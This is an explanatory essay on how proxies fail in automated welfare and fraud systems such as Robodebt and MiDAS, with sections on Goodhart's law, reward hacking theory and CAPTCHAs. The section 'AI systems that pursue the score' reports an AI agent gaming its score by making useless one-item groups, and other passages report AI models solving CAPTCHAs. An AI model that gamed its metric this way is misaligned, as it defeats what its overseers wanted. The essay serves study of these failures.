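The system treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. Suppose her benefit followed an invented rule, simpler than the real ones, that pays A$600 a fortnight and takes off 50 cents for every dollar of income above the first A$100. On an income of A$1,000 she would have been due only A$150, so the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, raising the total to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

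Another claimant also earned A$26,000 in those first 13 fortnights, but he cheated by claiming benefits while he was working and declaring no income. He was due nothing on A$2,000 a fortnight, so he owes the full A$7,800 he received. Averaging gives him the same A$1,000 a fortnight as the woman, and therefore the same debt of A$5,850. The system falsely accuses her and undercharges him. As in the invented town, no threshold could separate them, because the system has the same figures for both.

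The calculation also fails the repeat test that would have caught the fault in Universal Credit. If the woman had worked in the last half of one tax year, claimed in the first half of the next, and earned nothing else, averaging would have produced no debt, even though her entitlement would have been the same.

Better data would have helped her, because the system averaged wages over whatever period of employment the employer had reported. Exact dates would have kept her wages out of the fortnights when she was claiming, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have helped a casual worker who stayed with one employer all year and had four shifts one fortnight and none the next.

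*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reprints the overview of the July 2023 report by the Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry into the scheme. Before Robodebt, officers used mismatches between tax and benefit records as flags. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, and asked employers for details when a recipient couldn't explain the gap. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Recipients had to disprove the figures, sometimes for wages they had earned five years earlier. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

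In November 2019, the Federal Court declared in the *Amato* case that averaged income was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020. The New Daily (2023) puts that settlement at A$1.2 billion, which includes refunds and cancelled debts and so overlaps with the other figures.

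The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It objected to the method itself because, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) summarises it, the system made too little allowance for people who had earned less than one twenty-sixth of their annual income in a fortnight when they received benefits, so the results were often wrong. The anti-corruption investigation also found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one in 2015 by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other in 2017 by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

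The Ombudsman looked at the system's rules that year and was satisfied that it produced accurate debts from the information it had. He may have been right in a narrow sense, since the system presumably did the division correctly. But checking a system against its own rules cannot reveal a specification failure, which is a fault in the rules themselves.

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission accepted that officials could legitimately average a person's income if other evidence, such as her confirmation that her pay had been regular, showed that the result represented her real income. A measure can be valid for one group and purpose but invalid for others, so an agency can't justify a measure by saying that its staff have "always" used it.

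### MiDAS

Michigan automated a harder task, inferring a deliberate lie from a mismatch in records. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records. A claimant could come under suspicion if an employer had reported wages that she had not, or if the two gave different reasons why the job ended.

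The system created some of the mismatches itself. Claimants who sued over MiDAS in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, alleged in their complaint that the program spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed in March could therefore appear to have hidden wages. Robodebt averaged earnings in the same way, but over a longer period.

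The program then used a multiple-choice questionnaire to decide whether the claimant had meant to deceive. In it, the agency asked whether she had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits and why she had believed she was entitled to them. The claimants alleged that certain answers, or failing to reply within ten days, led automatically to a finding of fraud. The agency sent many of the questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The system could therefore treat an unopened message as evidence that someone had intended to deceive months or years earlier.

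When the agency found fraud, it could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus 12% interest. Someone who had received $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The agency collected by taking money from wages and tax refunds.

The state reviewed 22,427 of the cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. In 2018, Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* on a fuller review covering 2013 to 2015. It found that the fraud findings were wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases the software had decided alone and in 44% of the 22,589 cases where a person had been involved at some stage. That makes about 44,000 false accusations of fraud. Some of the accused had probably been overpaid by mistake, since the review overturned the fraud findings but did not necessarily clear people of any debt. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court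 allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which agreed that October to settle for $20 million.

Michigan officials did not need a theory of measurement to see that a claimant's silence is poor evidence of intent, but the theory shows where to look for the fault. Fraud depends partly on what the claimant knew, and the program measured nothing close to that.

### Labels that record suspicion

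Robodebt and MiDAS followed rules that people had written. Many newer systems learn their rules from past cases, each with a *label* that gives the supposed right answer. If the labels are wrong, the system learns to repeat the mistakes. If an agency trained a model on Michigan's fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 as they stood before the review, about 70% of the labels would be wrong.

A label can also be accurate but record something other than what an agency wants to detect. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent claims, but proving fraud requires knowing what the claimant intended. The department instead labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which covers both fraud and honest mistakes. Investigations later found that the model's errors fell unevenly by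 age and disability.

An invented example shows how that can happen. An agency has 1,000 claimants with steady hours and 1,000 with irregular hours, and ten people in each group commit fraud. Irregular income is harder to report, so another 100 people with irregular hours make honest mistakes, compared with 20 with steady hours. The agency labels all inaccurate claims alike, which gives 110 bad cases in the irregular group and 30 in the steady group. A program trained on these labels will correctly rate inaccurate claims as nearly four times as common among people with irregular hours. The agency reads this as a higher risk of fraud, even though fraud is equally common in both groups.

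If the agency now tests the program on new cases labelled in the same way, it will score well. That makes this fault harder to notice than a plainly bad rule. American courts have met a similar problem with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this counts people whom the police arrested by mistake and misses those who committed crimes but were never arrested. Comparing COMPAS with another tool that uses arrests would give false reassurance, because the two would share the error. (Even accurate labels can be missing for whole groups of people, which is a separate problem.)

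One remedy is to label a case as fraud only if someone proved it, but this leaves far fewer fraud cases, all from people whom investigators chose to pursue. An agency that uses the program to find claims that need correcting may reasonably prefer a large set of poor labels to a small set of good ones. It should then call the result a risk of error rather than a risk of fraud.

### A proxy that fails for one group

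Averaging annual pay over 26 fortnights gives the right figure for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, noted on Austaxpolicy that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging was likely to fail for the people who did so. Whiteford had warned about the method in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

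Robodebt shows that a proxy which suits most workers won't necessarily be right most of the time. A worker with a steady salary who declares it correctly produces no mismatch and never hears from the department, while an honest casual worker produces one almost every time. So most of the honest people the check flags are those for whom the proxy is wrong, much as the fraud test flagged people who had few records.

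The same fault has appeared in models that some American hospitals use to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex health problems. The models use the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how much care she needs. This is fair when patients have equal access to doctors, but a patient who has trouble getting care costs less than an equally ill patient who gets it easily. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of one such model by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

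Employers can make the same kind of mistake. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a company that uses past salary to measure an employee's quality. If women or members of some racial groups have been paid less for equally good work, the company will rate them as worse employees.

An agency that knows which group a proxy fails for can use a different proxy for that group, such as payslips for casual workers. In the hospital case, the designers could have built the system to predict a measure of health instead of cost. These are smaller changes than abandoning the system, but somebody first has to compare how well the proxy works for each group.

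### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston has turned discriminant validity into a statistical test. It checks whether a model predicts an *impermissible* outcome, one it should not track, at least as well as it predicts the outcome its designers intended it to predict. The intended outcome may not be directly observable, so a reasonable stand-in can be used in the test.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a fraud model mainly identifies disabled people. She needs the model's scores for a sample of claimants, and for each person she needs to know whether an investigator proved fraud and whether the claimant is disabled. The test then has five steps:

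1. She sets aside part of the sample and uses it to fit two curves, a procedure called *Platt scaling*. One converts the model's score into a probability of fraud, and the other converts the same score into a probability of disability.
2. For everyone else, she uses the curves to work out both probabilities.
3. She calculates how wrong each one was. A common measure is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability given to what turned out to be true. It is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Statisticians call it the *loss*.
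4. She subtracts each person's loss on fraud from the loss on disability. A positive result means that the score predicted fraud better for that person.
5. She ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, then puts the signs back and adds up the ranks. If the total is so far above zero that chance would rarely produce it, the model passes.

Suppose the score implies a 20% chance of fraud and a 60% chance of disability for an honest disabled woman. Her losses are −ln(0.8) = 0.22 and −ln(0.6) = 0.51, a difference of +0.29. For a disabled man who committed fraud, suppose it implies 30% and 90%. His losses are about 1.20 and 0.11, a difference of about −1.10 when calculated before rounding. If they were the only two people, her difference would have rank 1 and his rank 2, and the signed total would be 1 − 2 = −1. A real test would need a much larger sample.

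The test assumes that the model is at fault unless the evidence shows otherwise. Passing is therefore evidence in the model's favour, but if a model doesn't pass, it may be faulty, or the sample may be too small. When designers have several acceptable stand-ins for the intended outcome, a second version of the test ranks each person's losses across all the outcomes and checks whether the impermissible one tends to come last.

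Coston tried this test on a model that used test scores and university grades to predict success at law school. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of people, it predicted race better than it predicted first-year grades, overall grades or passing the bar exam. A version that she had trained to conceal race also failed. COMPAS failed for both age under 25 and race, though it missed narrowly on race, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 where the test required 0.025 or less.

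These results need careful interpretation because the loss depends on how common an outcome is. Coston writes that fitting a separate curve for each outcome removes the effect of such differences, but a large part of it appears to remain. In the law school data, 93% of people are recorded as white, and about half have first-year grades above the median. Even if the scores were random, the fitted curves would give everyone roughly a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For 93% of people, the loss would then be smaller for race than for grades.

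The concern about the law school model still holds despite this objection. Another statistic, the *AUC*, is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, and it does not depend on how common the outcome is. For the law school model, the AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. For COMPAS, it was 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.70 for a new arrest. Because these two figures are so close, COMPAS's failure on age is weaker evidence against it than the test alone suggests.

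The same problem makes the fraud test too easy. If 2% of claimants commit fraud and 30% are disabled, random scores give an average loss of about 0.10 on fraud and 0.61 on disability, so a worthless model would easily pass the fraud test. An analyst could avoid this by comparing how much the score improves on a plain guess for each outcome.

Even a sound pass would prove little by itself, as Coston says. It covers only the impermissible outcomes the analyst thought to name, and it doesn't show that the stand-in for the intended outcome is a good one. COMPAS could predict arrests better than it predicts race even if arrests are a poor measure of crime. The sample may also leave out people the agency will use the model on, as the COMPAS data leaves out defendants who stayed in custody and so had no opportunity to reoffend. For benefits, the most useful impermissible outcome to test would probably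 be honest mistakes, but an agency can't test for those if its labels combine them with fraud.

### "Every measure is imperfect"

An official who has to pay or refuse a million claims could accept this criticism and still ask what she should do instead. Caseworkers also rely on proxies. An agency that waits for a perfect measure of fraud will pay every impostor in the meantime, and the American losses during the pandemic show how expensive that can be. The Australian department argued similarly when it called averaging a "last resort" for people who had not supplied anything better. By that reasoning, if a recipient won't produce her payslips, the department has to use the information it has.

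The last-resort argument is weaker because the department had the power to ask employers, and its officers had done so for years. Averaging is also no more accurate when a recipient doesn't respond. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, so the department could expect averaging to become the usual method.

Measurement researchers don't demand perfection either. Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to state their assumptions and test them before using the results, and they acknowledge that this can take a long time. For Robodebt, the department had already run such a test. According to the Attorney-General's Department summary, in 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many favoured the recipient, and a department could accept errors of a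 few dollars. But a sample of 20 files would have been enough to show that the average was rarely exact and how large the errors were.

Testing a program is harder when the concept it measures includes intent, because the agency has no document like a payslip to show what a claimant knew. It can compare the program's results with investigators' conclusions, but investigators make mistakes too. The agency can also limit what it claims the program detects. Michigan could have used MiDAS only to look for possible overpayments, which payroll records can help to establish, and required an investigator to prove intent before the agency added a penalty.

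## The view that any proxy fails once it is relied on

Some economists and AI safety researchers would worry about a proxy even if the agency using it had done everything the measurement researchers ask and the proxy agreed with the criterion in almost every case staff examined. Staff examined those cases when nobody had a reason to interfere with the proxy, and the agency gives people a reason as soon as it starts using the proxy to make decisions.

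In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Most people now know *Goodhart's law* in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency. The strongest form of the view is that any proxy will fail if an organisation relies on it heavily enough.

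### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to group together as Goodhart's law. The simplest, *regressional* Goodhart, occurs even when nobody changes their behaviour. A score reflects both legitimacy and error, so an official who selects extreme scores also selects extreme errors.

Suppose each applicant has a true legitimacy L, and the agency sees only a score S = L + N, where N is error. Assume that L and N are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. A given score is then as likely to owe its size to error as to legitimacy, so the expected values of L and N must be equal. They must also add up to the score, which gives

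expected L, given S = *s*, is *s*/2.

If score and legitimacy are both measured in standard deviations of legitimacy, an applicant who scores −2 has an expected legitimacy of only −1. About 8% of applicants with that score are more legitimate than average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, because a statistician can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Here that means halving every score. This leaves everyone in the same order, so an agency that rejects the lowest-scoring 5% will still reject the same people. The correction can change the order when some files contain more error than others. The agency should multiply each score by the variance of L divided by the sum of the variances of L and N. If the error in the lodger's thin file has three times the variance of legitimacy, the multiplier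 is a quarter, and his score of −2 implies an expected legitimacy of −0.5. For a well-documented applicant the multiplier is still a half, so a score of −1.6 implies an expected legitimacy of −0.8. Provided the two groups are equally legitimate on average, the agency should doubt her more than him, even though her score is higher.

These calculations assume a normal curve, under which very large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how often very large errors occur (the tails of the error distribution). With long tails, selecting harder on the measure may do nothing for the true goal (the *weak* law) or work against it (the *strong* law). The extra zero typed by the payroll clerk is an error of this kind. An agency that investigates only the largest gaps between tax and benefit records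 might find mostly typing mistakes, even if gaps of ordinary size are a decent sign of fraud.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the relationship between the proxy and its target was observed. In the invented town, a person with one or two local utility bills is more likely to live there than a person with none. If the council therefore ranked applicants by their number of bills, a landlord who lives in another county and pays the bills for thirty flats would come first.

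In *causal* Goodhart, the organisation's own actions weaken the link between the proxy and what it is meant to indicate. A school district might notice that families with complete files are nearly always resident, and hold evenings where staff help any family fill in missing forms. This completes more files without changing where anyone lives, so a complete file becomes weaker evidence of residency. The district may have been right to hold the evenings, but it can no longer rely on complete files as much as it did before.

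*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different aims, such as a non-resident who parks in a friend's driveway once he learns that the council photographs cars at night. The social scientist Donald Campbell described this pressure at about the same time as Goodhart, and arguably before him. An organisation can also create the adversary by offering a reward. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposedly" historical, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A district that paid for tips about non-resident pupils would presumably also receive tips wrongly accusing residents.

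### A team rewarded only for fraud stopped

The same thing can happen inside an organisation when its staff or software pursue a target that leaves out something the organisation values. Suppose an agency values fraud stopped, F, and genuine users served, G, measured in suitable units, so that the total value is F + G. Neither can fall below zero, and the agency's resources limit it to combinations in which F² + G² is at most 100. At this limit, each extra unit of fraud stopped reduces service by more than the one before, much as tightening a threshold first rejects obvious impostors and then people with little recorded history. Management then rewards a team for F alone.

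| | Fraud stopped | Genuine users served | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Team has used up spare capacity | 4.4 | 9 | 13.4 |
| Best possible total | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Highest possible reward | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The reward works for a while, and a manager who checked halfway would be pleased. But the team has no reason to stop at the point that is best for the agency. It earns the highest reward by serving nobody, which leaves the agency worse off than before.

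Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world, but increasing any of them uses limited resources. A robot optimises a fixed objective that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that its objective includes.

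The main theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any given level. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, G cannot fall below zero, so the agency's loss is limited. Second, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for her. (Formally, the feasible states at or above any given level of utility must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns combined with rising costs are enough to ensure this second condition. The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops optimizing, whereas a real team would probably hesitate before refusing every applicant, if only to avoid bad press.

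Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The person can forbid the robot to change anything the objective omits, or she can revise the objective at short intervals, before the robot has changed much. For the agency, the first remedy would mean stopping more fraud without serving fewer genuine users. Both remedies require the agency to measure how many genuine users it serves, which many agencies don't do.

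Perhaps management could find a better target, one the team could pursue as hard as it liked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines such a target. A proxy is *hackable* if it ranks one policy open to the team above another while the true objective ranks them the other way round, and *unhackable* if this never happens. Suppose the council in the invented town gains 1 for every resident it admits and loses 5 for every outsider it admits.

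| Policy | Value to the council | Outsiders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0 | 500 |
| Require four signs | 8,500 | 500 |
| Require two signs | 9,000 | 400 |
| Require one sign | 7,500 | 0 |

The number of outsiders stopped is a hackable proxy because it ranks requiring four signs above requiring two, whereas the council prefers two. It also ranks requiring four signs the same as rejecting everyone. If even one outsider had forged all four signs, the team could get full marks only by rejecting everyone.

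Suppose an inspector awards 10 points for requiring either four signs or two, and none for requiring one. The points don't distinguish the four-sign rule from the two-sign rule, but they never reverse the council's ranking of the three policies, so the proxy is unhackable among them. But the team might be free to mix policies. It could apply the two-sign rule to a random nine applicants in ten and the one-sign rule to the tenth, which would be worth 8,850 to the council and earn an average of 9 points. The four-sign rule is worth 8,500 and earns 10, so a team that wanted points would switch to it from the mix, even though the mix is better for the council.

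Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are normally hackable. When the available policies include a full range of mixtures and small variations, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the objective treats every policy alike. When the set of policies is fixed and finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that simplifies or alters the objective somewhat. An agency might use this exception by letting staff choose only among a few rules it has already examined.

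The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, including a pair nobody would ever come across, and a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition for proxies that track the true objective under some existing policy. Hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a worse result, by the true objective, than that policy did. By this definition, the fraud team has not hacked its reward at a total of 14.1 but has at 10.

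The claim that any proxy fails is also too broad. If an agency knew that its proxy was never wrong by more than ε for any policy, the highest-scoring policy could be at most 2ε worse than the best one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, distinguishes this case from one where the error only looks small on tested examples and may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. Identity checks nearly always have only the weaker assurance, from a trial on ordinary applicants.

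### Impostors adapt and the designer tightens the test

*Strategic Classification* (2015) treats the contest with impostors as a game. A designer publishes a test, and each person then decides whether to change whatever the test measures. In the version in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), people adapt if the benefit of acceptance is at least as great to them as the burden of adapting. A designer who foresees this may set a stricter test than she would need if nobody adapted.

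Suppose acceptance is worth £100 to everyone, and a pass mark of 5 separated residents from outsiders well when the council first tried it.

| | Starting score | Cost of each extra point | Pass mark of 5 | Pass mark of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | 3 | £40 | Pays £80 and gets in | Would have to pay £120, gives up |
| Resident with full records | 8 | £40 | Gets in | Gets in |
| Resident with few records | 5 | £40 | Gets in | Pays £40 and gets in |
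| Housebound resident | 5 | £120 | Gets in | Would have to pay £120, gives up |

By raising the mark to 6, the council keeps out the impostor and loses the housebound resident, who has done nothing differently.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this harm as the *social burden*, the average cost that genuine users would have to bear to get in, whether or not they pay it. For the three residents, it rises from nothing to about £53. Milli and colleagues prove that if an institution becomes more accurate than it could be with the best test for people who don't adapt, the social burden must also rise. The proof assumes that looking more genuine always costs something and that people respond in the way that suits them best, though they doubt that real people calculate so exactly. They recommend that institutions consider thresholds between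 the one that ignores gaming and the one that best defeats it.

The housebound resident in the table loses because adapting is harder for her. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) analyses two groups that differ in this way but face the same threshold. Over a range of thresholds, the institution rejects genuine applicants from the group that finds adapting harder while admitting impostors from the other. An audit of acceptance rates may miss this problem, since a test can accept equal shares of both groups and still require one group to do more to be accepted, according to *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022).

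The problem is worse if impostors have the lowest costs, because tightening a test helps only where adapting is harder for impostors than for the people they imitate. A fraud ring that files thousands of applications can spread the price of a forging tool over all of them. Suppose the ring also starts at 3 but pays only £10 a point. The council would have to raise the mark to 14 before the ring gave up, and by then every resident in the table would have given up too.

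The council could keep the test secret. That would slow impostors down, but residents wouldn't know which papers to bring. Some people also adapt by actually meeting the criterion, as when a family moves into a school district to get a place at a school there, and the district has no reason to prevent that.

### CAPTCHAs

*CAPTCHAs*, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, have gone through this cycle in public for more than twenty years. The name stands for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". Website owners wanted to stop programs (*bots*) from using services meant for people, so the genuine user is a person and the impostor is a bot. In the early versions, the proxy was the ability to read distorted letters.

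*Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people, describes how CAPTCHA puzzles became harder for both bots and people as methods of beating them improved. It recommends that websites stop using reCAPTCHAv2, a version from Google that uses checkboxes and picture grids. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) reports that bots solved 85% to 100% of the puzzles, mostly above 96%, whereas people solved 50% to 85%. Bots were also faster on every type except Google's picture grids, where the times were similar.

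At such rates the test raises the share of bots among the visitors a website lets in. If 1,000 people and 1,000 bots try a puzzle that 70% of people and 96% of bots can solve, 700 people and 960 bots get through. The share of bots rises from 50% to 58%, and the website turns away 300 people. Real websites allow several attempts, and a puzzle still takes a little of a bot owner's time and money, so the real effect is less perverse.

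Picture-grid CAPTCHAs then failed too. United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* reports that in 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used YOLOv8, an object-recognition model, to solve Google's image challenges with 100% accuracy.

Designers have responded with puzzles that require several steps, such as dragging pieces into place. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because basic programs could already solve them. On 20 newer types of puzzle, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and the best AI agent 40%. In *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a test by the company Roundtable, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of reCAPTCHAv2 challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. Many of GPT-5's attempts failed because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out.

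Results from 2026 vary widely with the choice of puzzle. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduced 27 formats designed to be easy for people and hard for AI models. On the project's results page, people score 98.8%, while the best agent, running on GPT-5.2, scores 5.9% on a subset of the puzzles and costs $6.02 per attempt. But *HLL*, a test from June 2026, found that GPT-5.4 solved 70.4% of puzzles on cluttered web pages, with perfect scores on five of the ten types and scores between 22% and 64% on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall on clean pages, though it still made mistakes.

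The 5.9% shows that designers can still find a gap between people and machines, but it is little evidence of how long the gap will last once attackers have a reason to beat the puzzles. An attacker can also train a model to solve them. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026) collected the puzzles in use on 2,095 websites, and a small model its researchers trained on synthetic examples outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI companies have released stronger general models since these tests, so current scores are probably higher.

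A blind person can't solve a puzzle that exists only as a picture, and a high average score among sighted volunteers won't show this problem. What these checks should test for may also be changing. When a genuine customer asks an AI agent to book her train ticket, the visitor to the website is a program.

### AI systems that pursue the score

An agency might use an AI system to tune its fraud rules, and a powerful enough system might deliberately game the score it is given to optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured what happens when language models optimise a learned score, did not expect its models to be powerful enough to manipulate that score. It warned that later models might be, and that its results might then no longer hold.

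*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a report on AI agents that ran experiments to improve other software, shows that a system can ruin a measure without any manipulation. One agent had to sort items into a hierarchy of groups, and its score depended partly on how alike the items in each group were. The agent raised its score by creating more and smaller groups, until the deepest levels held one item each and the hierarchy was useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added another measure. Across 15 runs and more than 150 rounds of changes, the agent never met all three standards of usability at once, which suggests that the standards conflicted and that more tuning would not have helped.

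This evidence comes from one task, and the same report found no such failure in a second system with a single target, but it does fit the formal results. The agent did what its score rewarded, and it had no instruction that a group of one is pointless. A fraud team knows without being told that it shouldn't reject every applicant, but software that tunes a threshold to maximise fraud stopped has no such limit unless an engineer adds one. Without that limit, it can reach the bottom row of the table in an afternoon.

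### Errors on the first day

The main objection to this view is that many false rejections happen before anyone has had time to adapt. Robodebt's averaging was already giving wrong figures in the department's 2014 test, before any claimant could have gamed it. The manual workers in Jharkhand had rough fingers before the state installed any scanners, and the lodger already had no gas bill when the council switched its system on. Goodhart's law explains how a good proxy gets worse, but these proxies were poor from the start, which a lack of construct validity explains better.

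Defenders of the view could answer that regressional Goodhart produces errors from the first decision. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that including it would make the definition very broad. The objection seems right. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure, but in the regressional case the score tracks legitimacy as well in the tenth year as in the first week.

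A better answer is that new checks are responses to cheating on old ones. If a school district buys number-plate data because some families forged their utility bills, even the first resident it wrongly turns away is rejected partly because of those forgeries. But the forgeries explain only why the district wanted a new proxy, not why it chose one that tracks where a car is rather than where a child lives.

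An agency could measure how much each explanation contributes. In the first month, it would investigate a random sample of applicants to find out which were genuine, then count how many of those the original threshold had rejected. It would repeat this with a new sample after every tightening. The wrongful rejections in the first month come from the proxy itself, and most of any later increase comes from the contest with impostors. By that count, almost all of Robodebt's errors would come from the proxy, whereas many of the people who now fail CAPTCHAs would probably have passed the early ones.

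## The view that institutions let the errors stand

Robodebt calculated wrong debts because it used a bad proxy, but that doesn't explain why the scheme ran for years after the department's own test had shown that averaged debts rarely matched the true ones. Scholars who study how agencies treat the public ask whether anyone inside the agency could see the errors, and what that person would have gained by correcting them.

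Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, two American scholars of public policy, gave this approach much of its vocabulary in their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*. An *administrative burden* is what a person has to bear to deal with the state. She has to find out that a benefit exists and whether she qualifies (a learning cost), fill in forms and collect papers (a compliance cost), and put up with the stress or shame of being treated as a suspect (a psychological cost). Herd and Moynihan see these burdens largely as political choices, whereas economists who defend ordeals see them as a filter that an agency can tune. Legislators who could never win a vote to cut a benefit can save some of the same money by making the benefit hard to claim.

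Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights until 2020, made a harsher version of the argument about computer systems. In a 2019 report to the General Assembly, he warned of a "digital welfare dystopia". He argued that governments presented their new systems as neutral technical improvements but often introduced them with smaller budgets, narrower eligibility and tougher sanctions.

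Critics of this kind make three claims that differ in strength and need different evidence.

| Claim about false rejections | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They are invisible | Nobody followed up rejected applicants, and the agency changed course once somebody did | Complaints or audits had already reached the people in charge |
| They are tolerated | Someone with the power to act received a warning and did nothing | The agency acted soon after the warning |
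| They are wanted | Officials made turning away genuine users a goal, or refused a check that would have stopped as much fraud with fewer false rejections | Officials adopted such a check when somebody offered it |

Savings alone are poor evidence that an agency wants the errors it makes. Every rejection saves money, right or wrong, so an agency sincerely trying to stop fraud would also save money from its mistakes.

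### Rejections that leave no trace

A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it lends to him. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, where the true answer is known only for people who were treated in a certain way. An agency that pays an impostor may hear about it later, when the real owner of the identity complains. If it refuses a genuine applicant and she gives up, nothing reveals the mistake. A manager who learns only from the mistakes she hears about will therefore see mostly false acceptances and keep tightening the check.

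An applicant who gives up can even improve the agency's reported results, because the agency can count her abandoned claim as fraud prevented. The Social Security Administration's spokesperson came close to doing this with the flagged people who never resubmitted their requests. This way of counting makes no distinction between a widow who can't get to the office and a fraud ring that the check stopped.

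If the agency trains a program on its past cases, the widow's case also becomes an example of an impostor's claim. In an invented example, an agency can check 800 claims a year, and in the first year it checks 400 from casual workers and 400 from people with steady jobs. In both groups, 5% of claimants are impostors, and every impostor drops the claim when the agency checks it. Genuine claimants with steady jobs always find their payslips, but of every 380 genuine casual workers the agency checks, 40 can't gather the papers and give up.

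The agency records each abandoned claim as fraud. Every year it retrains its program on the previous year's records, and the program divides the next 800 checks among the groups in proportion to the fraud recorded in each.

| | Checks on casual / steady workers | Impostors stopped | Genuine users who gave up | Fraud recorded among casual / steady workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 / 400 | 40 | 40 | 60 / 20 |
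| After one retraining | 600 / 200 | 40 | 60 | 90 / 10 |
| After two retrainings | 720 / 80 | 40 | 72 | 108 / 4 |

Fraud is equally common in the two groups, but after two rounds of retraining, nine out of ten checks fall on casual workers. Recorded fraud has risen from 80 cases to 112, but the agency still stops 40 impostors a year. The 32 additional cases are all genuine users, yet the manager can report the rise as a 40% improvement.

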